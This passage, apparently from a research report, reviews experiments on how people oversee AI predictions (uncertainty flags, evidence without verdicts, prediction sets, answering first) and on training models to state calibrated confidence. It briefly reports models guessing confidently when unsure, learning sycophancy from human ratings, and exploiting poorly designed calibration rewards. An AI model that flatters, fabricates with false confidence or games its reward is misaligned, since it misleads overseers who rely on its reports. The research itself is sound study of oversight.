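An earlier experiment had suggested that a verbal flag might help. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were right. For some of these participants, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Others saw impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

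The first-person phrase raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw such phrases were right 47.8% of the time, compared with 33.0% of those who saw no flags. They did no worse when the AI was right. The impersonal version had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People with no AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%.

But the researchers had placed the flags at random, so a flagged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Random flags do little harm when the AI is wrong half the time. A flag with the impersonal wording raised people's accuracy by 15.2 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 when the AI was right. If those effects held for an AI that was right 75% of the time, each random flag would reduce the chance of a correct final answer by about 5 points. With the first-person wording, the gains and losses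 would roughly cancel out.

Villavicencio and colleagues used a similar design with numerical scores and found no gain in accuracy. The two experiments also used different AI answers and different ways of choosing what to flag, so comparing them does not show that words work better than numbers.

Many people find verbal expressions of uncertainty more intuitive than numerical ones, and Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misread the numbers. But small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

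| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Few designers would expect "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" to differ by 32 points. "I'm not sure" is also too imprecise for many uses. Software could attach it to a prediction with a 70% chance of being right or to one with a 30% chance, and most people would reject both predictions. A number distinguishes the two, and a hospital can later score it against the outcome. The hospital could also assign each phrase a fixed range and print the number beside it, although none of these experiments tested that.

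Verbal flags can also make people less willing to use a product. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges reduced willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, so a company might hesitate to add them even if they improved decisions.

### When the flag is always on

If every answer carries a warning, an overseer can't use it to decide which answers to check. The disclaimer in the trial by Bo and colleagues appeared on every answer, yet it had the best result on the LSAT questions. Perhaps a general reminder is enough when people have already worked out their own answer. But each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, and the researchers expect people to stop noticing it with longer use, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

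*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, found only weak and mixed evidence that general warnings help. In one study, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. A hospital could check its records and warn radiologists, for example, that its software often misses small tumours in dense breast tissue. Such a warning could cover errors the software makes with high confidence.

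An AI that flags selectively can still cause alarm fatigue if it is bad at telling its errors from its correct predictions. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that flagging the more uncertain half of the models' placements would catch 57–68% of the wrong ones but also flag 41–48% of the right ones. At those rates, mammography software that is right on 90% of images would flag about six errors and 40 correct predictions per hundred images. Only about one flag in seven would mark an error, and radiologists might soon stop taking the flags seriously.

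### What people infer from a missing flag

Poelitz and colleagues also tested how people respond to accurate and inaccurate flags. They asked 210 people whether they would accept recorded moves from the puzzle game. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Most participants could not see the piece the AI had chosen, so they had to rely on its message.

| What the AI's message contained | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
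|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus doubt that researchers added to about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus doubt wherever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |

The precise description helped a great deal without any confidence figure, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Accurate flags helped further, but the researchers could place them only because they knew which moves were wrong. Flags based on the model's own uncertainty were barely better than random, since 69% of them fell on wrong moves and about 64% of all moves were wrong. Compared with the description alone, these flags lowered acceptance of right moves by 18 percentage points and of wrong moves by only 7, though neither change was statistically significant.

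The flags based on the model's uncertainty may also have falsely reassured people. People accepted the wrong moves that these flags missed 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the same moves when they saw only descriptions. The difference is small, and the researchers did not test whether it was due to chance. With the accurate flags, people accepted unflagged errors less often than with descriptions alone (37% compared with 51%).

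Kim and colleagues' results are in the same direction as those for accurate flags. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw any. Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful in general, although one participant reported assuming that the AI was usually right when it seemed confident.

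These experiments were short, and each person judged only a limited number of cases. Someone who uses a system for months may learn that its unflagged answers are nearly always right and stop checking them. Most of the time this would be sensible. In the opening example, the software is right on 78 of the 80 unflagged images, so a radiologist who accepted them all would make only two errors.

Those two errors could still be serious, and they are hard to catch if the radiologist's first impression is also wrong. In the trivia tournament, teams often rejected a correct suggestion when another AI assistant had agreed with their wrong answer. A hospital could estimate how many errors go unflagged by having radiologists read a random sample of the unflagged images before they see the software's prediction.

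## Holding the answer back, and what the friction costs

A radiologist who reads an image before seeing the software's prediction has no prediction to copy. A hospital could make this routine for every image. It could also have the software show evidence without a prediction, or give a set of possible answers instead of one. Each design makes the overseer do more of the thinking, which takes time and may leave some of the AI's knowledge unused.

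### Evidence without a verdict

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to decide and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The choice was hypothetical, though, and they might choose differently at the end of a long shift.

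Prudence illustrates Miller's proposal for evaluative AI. A radiologist who suspects a cyst would see the evidence for and against a cyst, and could then ask about a tumour. Miller argues that evaluative AI suits experts because they tend to narrow a problem to a few options by intuition and then test each one. It also gives them no recommendation to fixate on.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that does this for images of possible skin cancers. It measures how strongly each feature supports a diagnosis by its weight of evidence, which in its standard form is:

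weight of evidence = log [P(feature | diagnosis) / P(feature | any other diagnosis)]

Suppose spiky edges appear in 40% of tumours and 5% of harmless shadows. The ratio is 8, so its logarithm is positive and the edges are evidence for a tumour. If another feature appears in 10% of tumours and 40% of harmless shadows, the ratio is 1/4 and the feature is evidence against a tumour. If the features are independent, together they double the odds of a tumour, because 8 × 1/4 = 2.

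The software could do this sum itself. When it withholds its verdict, the radiologist has to do the sum instead, and may do it worse. The design therefore makes most sense if the software finds the right evidence but sometimes weighs it badly, or if the radiologist has evidence to add.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore the options. Reading a hundred mammograms a day involves high stakes, but the decisions are frequent and leave little time for each. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also warns that the approach takes more effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

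### Fact-checking with the verdict removed

*Human-AI Complementarity* describes several rounds of experiments in which Google DeepMind tested showing people an AI's evidence without its verdict. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers based the fact-checker's confidence on how often 50 runs agreed.

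The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, while the majority verdict of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. Using the raters' majority verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was bad at. They compared ten separate groups of about 72 raters. One group worked without the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of its output.

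| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below raters alone |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly below raters alone |

Showing people evidence without the AI's verdict was the only form of help that significantly raised their overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score made people worse at catching the AI's errors. Search results without selected quotations made little difference, so selecting the quotations probably mattered. The quotations came word for word from web pages and could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong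 conclusion from them.

In a further round, 264 raters saw the evidence, and the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%. The researchers compare this with the 89.3% from unaided raters in the first round, but the later raters came from the same pool and many may have had more practice. When they tested unaided raters again later, combined accuracy was 90.3%, so the evidence itself may account for less than the full two points.

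### Evidence instead of an explanation, or beside one

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that evidence can also make people too reluctant to accept correct answers. They asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and a third had only an AI-written explanation.

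| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Right answers accepted (implied) | Wrong answers caught (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI-written explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 98% | 41% |

The last two columns are approximate, calculated from the acceptance rate, the accuracy and the 30% error rate. People with the three paragraphs caught the most errors but also rejected about one right answer in six. They were especially reluctant to accept answers that drew on several parts of an article. Perhaps the paragraphs left out information people needed, so they rejected answers they couldn't confirm.

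Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the best design would depend on how accurate the AI was. If people kept accepting and rejecting answers at these rates, they would be more accurate with the explanation than with the paragraphs whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 92% of the time with the explanation and 84% with the paragraphs. But with the explanation they would still miss about six in ten of the AI's errors, which could be unacceptable if those errors were undetected cancers. The researchers had asked a model to justify every answer, but it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A more one-sided explanation would presumably have done worse.

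An explanation may do less harm if people can easily check the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen, and some people also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation changed these rates significantly.

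The explanations did reduce checking. Without one, 83% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of those who saw the two kinds of explanation. Even these figures are higher than in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, where only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. A designer who wants overseers to read the evidence should probably put it on the same screen.

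Because every group had the evidence, the experiment cannot show that the evidence itself reduced overreliance. Participants who declined a prediction could also easily ask for more research instead. In early trials without a time limit, people had judged the claims themselves, often reading the documents and ignoring the AI. The researchers changed the task so that people would pay attention to its predictions.

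### A set instead of a single answer

A prediction set lists all the answers that remain reasonably likely. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing which answers to include. A developer first tests the model on *n* cases with known answers and gives each case a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. For a new case *x*, the set is:

C(x) = {y : score(x, y) ≤ q}

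Here *y* is a possible answer, and *q* is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the earlier scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. The developer chooses α, the share of cases in which the set may omit the right answer. If the new cases come from the same population as the earlier ones, the set will include the right answer in at least 1 − α of cases on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

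Suppose a hospital tests its software on 99 images and chooses α = 10%. The cut-off *q* is then the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. An image rated 60% cyst, 30% tumour and 10% normal tissue produces the set {cyst, tumour}, while one rated 97% normal produces {normal}. The radiologist can therefore learn something about the software's uncertainty from the size of the set.

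*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment with 450 people on three tasks, including recognising objects in photographs and emotions in text. On all three, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. The effects were medium-sized, from 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. People also answered fastest with conformal sets on two tasks, but on the emotion task those without a list were fastest, probably because a list takes time to read. The experiment did not compare the sets with a single best answer and its probability, so it does not show which of the two is better.

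The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound to a radiologist. If 5% of images show a tumour, software could leave "tumour" off its list of possible answers for all of them and still meet a 90% target, as long as its lists included the right answer for 95% of the other images. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) proposes a way to cover rare classes more evenly and simulates how this would affect two kinds of overseer. An expert who always recognises the right answer when it is listed is correct as often as the list includes it. Someone who picks from the list at random does worse as the list gets longer. Most real overseers are presumably somewhere in between.

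A bare set also leaves out information that the overseer may need. The set {cyst, tumour} looks the same whether the software gives a tumour a 20% or an 80% chance. A hospital that recalls every patient whose chance of cancer is above 4% cannot apply that rule to a bare set, and the set in the example would omit a tumour rated at 14%. The hospital could check how often the sets contained the right diagnosis, but it could not score the probabilities the software had assigned to each one. Printing the probabilities beside the answers would solve these problems, but it would also show the overseer the numbers that the design was meant to withhold.

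For a quantity such as the width of a tumour, the equivalent of a set is a range, for example 8 to 14 millimetres. People may take the middle of the range as the estimate, much as some participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues focused on the median of several analyses.

### What people make of "more likely"

An AI can also withhold its probability and say only which answer is more likely. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (July 2026), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid reported how people interpret such advice. DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice. The researchers showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" and could revise their estimate. The advice was right for 76.3% of the photographs.

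The table compares some of their revisions with those Bayes' rule would give. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The calculation uses the AI's actual error rates and assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's.

| First estimate that the person is over 21 | Advice | Typical revised estimate | Estimate by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
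| 2.5% | More likely over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | More likely over 21 | 53% | 69% |
| 70% | More likely over 21 | About 70% | 87% |
| 97.6% | More likely under 21 | 78% | 91% |

People changed their estimates a lot when the advice contradicted a confident estimate and hardly at all when it agreed with them. They seem to have read "more likely over 21" to mean the probability was above 50%, so someone who already believed that had no reason to change. Kovach and colleagues described the average pattern well with a simple rule in which people keep their estimate if the advice agrees with it and otherwise move it 56% of the way towards 50%.

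The large revisions may have been wise, because people were much less reliable than their confident estimates implied. Their first estimates were on the right side of 50% for only 61.8% of the photographs. Ignoring agreement is harder to defend, because a radiologist who thinks a tumour is 70% likely should become more confident when separate evidence from the software also suggests a tumour.

After the advice, people's estimates were on the right side of 50% for 66.2% of the photographs, about ten percentage points below the AI. The researchers had told half the participants how accurate the AI was and how often it correctly recognised people over and under 21. These participants revised their estimates in much the same way as the others. They could not infer from these averages whether a particular "more likely" meant 51% or 99%.

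No group saw the AI's probability for each photograph, so the experiment does not show how much seeing it would have helped. When Kovach and colleagues reanalysed data from radiologists who had seen exact probabilities, they found hints of the same pattern, so showing the probability may correct only part of the problem.

### Answering before seeing the AI

Participants in the photograph experiment had to commit to an estimate before they saw the advice, which is a common form of cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted cognitive forcing from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to interrupt snap diagnoses. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

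The experiment compared six conditions, and each person worked under up to two of them:

- no AI;
- an immediate suggestion with an explanation;
- the same suggestion and explanation, with the AI's confidence shown when it was unsure;
- the person's own answer first, followed by the suggestion and a chance to revise;
- a 30-second wait before the suggestion appeared;
- a suggestion that appeared only if the person clicked a button.

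The last three were the cognitive forcing designs.

| Found the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the share of people who accepted the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. It more than tripled the share who found the right one, though people without AI still did far better on those meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so answering first had no clear advantage over waiting 30 seconds. This fits Hullman's suspicion, described earlier, that a simple interruption may account for much of the benefit.

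Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, cognitive forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% on the meals the AI got right, which offset most of the gain on the meals it got wrong. If both effects stayed the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by two to three percentage points.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for willingness to use the system often, but these differences were not statistically significant. Across individuals, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. If an organisation chose the design its staff liked best, they might therefore catch fewer of the AI's errors.

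Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing helped participants with high and low need for cognition by similar amounts on the first step of the task, spotting the ingredient to replace. It helped those with a high need for cognition more in reaching a completely correct answer. When the AI was wrong, their share of such answers rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' share rose from 3% to 6%, a change that was not statistically significant.

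Forcing experts to deliberate could suppress useful intuition. Miller cites a study of stomach and bowel diagnoses in which intuition produced better results than a methodical search through hypotheses. Unlike a compulsory checklist, asking for a quick first answer avoids much of this problem, because it records the expert's intuition before the AI can influence it.

Later experiments suggest that committing to an answer first gives limited protection. In Anthropic's trial, analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases where the agent opposed them. In the trial by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered first, but people still resisted wrong advice more often when the advice left out the final answer. An overseer's first answer may therefore be more useful as a record of independent judgment than as a defence against a persuasive AI.

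### False alarms in an English exam

*Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that supports asking overseers for their own evidence. It took place at the Duolingo English Test, an online exam whose results affect university admissions and visas. Software flags people who appear to be copying text instead of composing it, and proctors review the recordings. The researchers added fabricated alerts to old recordings of honest test takers and gave them to proctors as ordinary work. The proctors regularly scored above 90% on checks of their accuracy, yet they upheld half of the fabricated alerts.

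Duolingo then changed the instructions to describe alerts as preliminary and to require proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding them. Proctors went from rejecting 50% of fabricated alerts to rejecting 71%, while their rejection rate for genuine alerts rose only from 9% to 13%.

On those figures, the new instructions reduce total mistakes as long as there are fewer than about five genuine alerts for every false one. Lee puts the software's false-positive rate at 1%. If 1% of 10,000 test takers copy text and the software flags all of them, it would raise 100 genuine alerts and 99 false ones. The new instructions would then clear about 21 more honest people and let about four more cheats through. Most exam boards would probably accept that trade, since someone falsely accused could lose a university place.

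The researchers compared one study with a later one and did not assign proctors to the two sets of instructions at random, so something else may have contributed to the change in results. Real false alarms may also be harder to reject than the fabricated ones, which were attached to recordings where the software had found nothing suspicious. Still, the new instructions required no new software, and proctors had something specific to find, which gave them more to do than a general instruction to be sceptical would have.

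### The price in time

The value of a pause depends on how often it leads someone to correct an error:

time per extra error corrected = added time per case / (AI error rate × rise in error recovery)

In the meal experiment, waiting added 30 seconds, and cognitive forcing as a whole raised detection of wrong ingredients by 19 percentage points. The table assumes that a wait would produce the same rise with AI systems of different accuracy.

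| AI accuracy | Added time per extra error corrected |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7 minutes |
| 75% | 11 minutes |
| 90% | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 4.4 hours |

A hospital would gladly spend 26 minutes to find a missed cancer, but a shop would not spend that long correcting a misfiled invoice. The calculation also leaves out the right answers that people abandon. Adding the pause only to the images that the software flags would reduce the time per extra correction to about seven minutes, if the software is right on 60% of those images, as in the earlier example.

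Other designs add more or less time than this. In the study by Irons and colleagues, reading the full article took about 20 seconds longer per answer than reading an explanation. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, comparing several analyses added more than two minutes. In the photograph experiment, people took a median of four seconds to give their first estimate. Answering first can therefore add little time when a judgment is quick, but it may double the work if the overseer would otherwise only have checked a long analysis.

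### Abandonment and habit

Holding the answer back cannot help people who stop using the system. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that in consumer products and routine decisions "users typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", even useful ones. Riva expects professionals in medicine and law to be more tolerant. This is expert opinion, without figures on how many people leave, but it is plausible because the same article describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across many tasks. Hospital staff who are required to use a system may still look for ways around the extra step.

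The simplest way to get around a prompt is to stop reading it. Lee describes coding agents that ask for approval of every file or function until the developer clicks "yes" each time without reading. Asking only once, at the end, can have the same result, because the developer has too many changes to review and approves them all. Lee recommends that agents present their assumptions early and divide the work into a few steps that a person can check.

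Hospitals face a similar problem with prescribing software that warns about drug interactions, since doctors routinely override the warnings. A high override rate does not by itself prove that doctors have stopped reading them. If only one warning in seven matters, an attentive doctor should override the other six. A rise over time in the share of important warnings that doctors override would be evidence of habituation.

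An organisation could look for this by planting cases with known answers in its ordinary work, as Duolingo did, and repeating the test every few months. If radiologists must answer first, the hospital should also track the accuracy of those first answers. A radiologist could enter "no cancer" on every image just to reveal the software's prediction, and the records would still show an independent reading each time.

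### When practice changes what helps

The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues took about 15 minutes, and the photograph experiment took about 40. In the photograph experiment, people used the advice in much the same way at the end as at the beginning, but that is weak evidence about how they would use it daily for months.

Google DeepMind's researchers returned to the same pool of raters after many had gained practice. Individual raters working alone were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, showing them its evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy. Showing them its full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than working alone.

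The researchers did not follow the same raters throughout, and the raters' growing skill may explain the result better than boredom with the design. The result still suggests that withholding the verdict can matter after the evidence has stopped helping. On difficult cases, practised overseers may do just as well without help, and showing them an unreliable verdict can make their judgments worse.

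## Whether a model can be trained to invite disagreement honestly

An honest invitation to disagree appears more often when the model is likely to be wrong, and it states a doubt that could change the answer. If mammography software prompted the radiologist to recheck one edge of every image, regardless of its findings, the prompt would take time and carry no information. Developers would have to train a model to invite disagreement honestly, and the usual training methods tend to reward the opposite.

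### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, proves that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests it examined graded answers this way. The tenth could give some credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for an answer with made-up details.

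Some ignorance is unavoidable. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has had only its first stage of training to make up at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to admit when it doesn't know, but a model that always guesses scores higher than one that knows the same facts and admits when it is unsure. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

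Human ratings can make the problem worse. In a common stage of training, people compare answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the second model learns this preference. Raters also reward agreement. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work that traced sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, partly to such ratings. A model trained on such ratings could learn to sound certain and then back down as soon as the overseer objects.

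### A penalty for wrong answers

One remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then:

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if the model's confidence *p* is greater than the threshold *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain.

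The penalty can reflect how much harm an error does. A hospital that considers a missed cancer 24 times as bad as a needless recall could set the penalty for a wrong all-clear at 24 points. The software should then give an all-clear only when it is more than 96% sure, which matches the 4% recall threshold discussed earlier.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its confidence threshold, so that the same model can guess more freely in a quiz than in a clinic. They also want the popular tests to adopt the penalty for wrong answers, because a few separate honesty tests would have little effect while many others reward guessing. They argue for this change but do not test whether it would produce more honest models.

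Even if it did, "I don't know" gives an overseer little information. Software that assigns a 60% probability to a harmless cyst and 30% to a tumour would abstain if it needed 75% confidence to answer, although the radiologist could use both figures.

### A reward for accurate confidence

A second remedy rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They subtracted the Brier score of the model's stated confidence, *q*:

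reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, two lines of algebra show what the model should do:

expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

expected reward = p − expected Brier score = p² − (q − p)²

The last term disappears only when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, *p*², grows with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If its chance of being right is 60%, its expected score is 0.36 when it states 60% and 0.20 when it states 100%.

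Both parts of the reward matter. If developers rewarded only the Brier score, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. The same problem returns if the full reward uses the logarithmic score, another standard measure, in place of the Brier score. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while the absurd answer would earn 0.

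Damani and colleagues used the combined reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Calibration gap | AUROC | Accuracy on other tasks | Gap on other tasks | AUROC on other tasks |
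|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 53 | 54% | 53.3% | 40 | 54% |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 50% | 53.9% | 46 | 50% |
| Right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 3 | 69% | 56.2% | 21 | 68% |

The new reward nearly closed the calibration gap on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. It also raised the AUROC from 50% to 69%, which matters more for deciding when to invite disagreement. At 69%, though, many wrong answers still get as much confidence as right ones. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's stated confidence was off by an average of 21 points, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

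Asking a model to think about its uncertainty helped much less than training it with the new reward. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence reduced the gap only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the new reward had a gap of 9 points even without such an analysis. Training a separate model to predict errors worked nearly as well on familiar questions, with a gap of 7 points and an AUROC of 66%. On other tasks, its AUROC was only 58%, and running two models takes more compute.

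*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploited poorly designed calibration rewards and lost accuracy mainly on harder questions, where an overseer most needs a good answer. Even among sounder rewards, some made models relatively overconfident and others underconfident. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

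A model can give an accurate confidence figure without offering an alternative answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning can leave a model with most of its probability on a single answer, and proposes training it to reason about a range of possible answers instead. This training would suit software meant to show the radiologist the closest alternative.

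### A reward for the reader's accuracy

A third remedy is to judge the model by how well people predict after reading its answer. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated predictions.

First, the model writes many answers to the same open-ended request, and another model summarises them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appears. If a claim appears in 90% of the answers, the summary states it with high confidence. The original model learns to write like these summaries.

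Second, the model writes a paragraph about a topic without seeing the specific question that will follow. A simulated reader then uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the model receives:

reward = log(probability the reader gives to the right answer)

The model scores −0.51 when a reader assigns 60% probability to the right answer, and −3.0 when the reader assigns it 5%. The model gains nothing under this scoring by writing a deliberately wrong paragraph, because the reader would then put little or no probability on the right answer.

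Band and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Its readers made significantly better calibrated predictions, with similar or better accuracy, than readers of the same model trained only to be factual. This held for both human and simulated readers. The training used trivia questions, but the benefit carried over to science questions and short biographies.

In one biography, the model wrote that it was uncertain whether Rory Byrne, a Formula One designer, was born in Ireland or Scotland. It was right to be unsure of his birthplace, but both suggestions were wrong, because Byrne was born in South Africa.

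The method comes closest to what oversight needs, since it rewards the effect on a person's judgment. But the researchers told their readers to ignore anything they already knew, whereas an overseer is valuable largely because of what they know. A version for oversight would have to reward the model when a radiologist with their own evidence reaches the right decision. It would also need a realistic simulated radiologist, because if the simulated one accepted the software's predictions too readily, the model could learn to write for someone who never objects.

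### What the laboratories ask of their models

AI companies ask for something like honest invitations to disagree in their own documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's public Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Supporting agency means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves".

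*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that allows the model to point out overlooked consequences and "help the user reflect", but says it must not treat its guess about what a user will eventually want "as a decision the user has already made". By Mowshowitz's account, the spec also instructs the model to flag any disagreement with decisions people have made. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models covers similar ground but, as Mowshowitz describes it, relies more on character and virtue than on rules.

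Under the Spec, the model should raise considerations "when appropriate", but a developer still has to decide in training how doubtful a prediction must be before the model does so. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so the model learns little from them about hard cases.

Models also don't always follow the documents. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), OpenAI tested its models on 596 short conversations and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o complied with the Spec in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The conversations were mostly simple and everyday, and the score gave serious and minor lapses equal weight. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Spec prohibited sycophancy.

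### Hedges that carry little information

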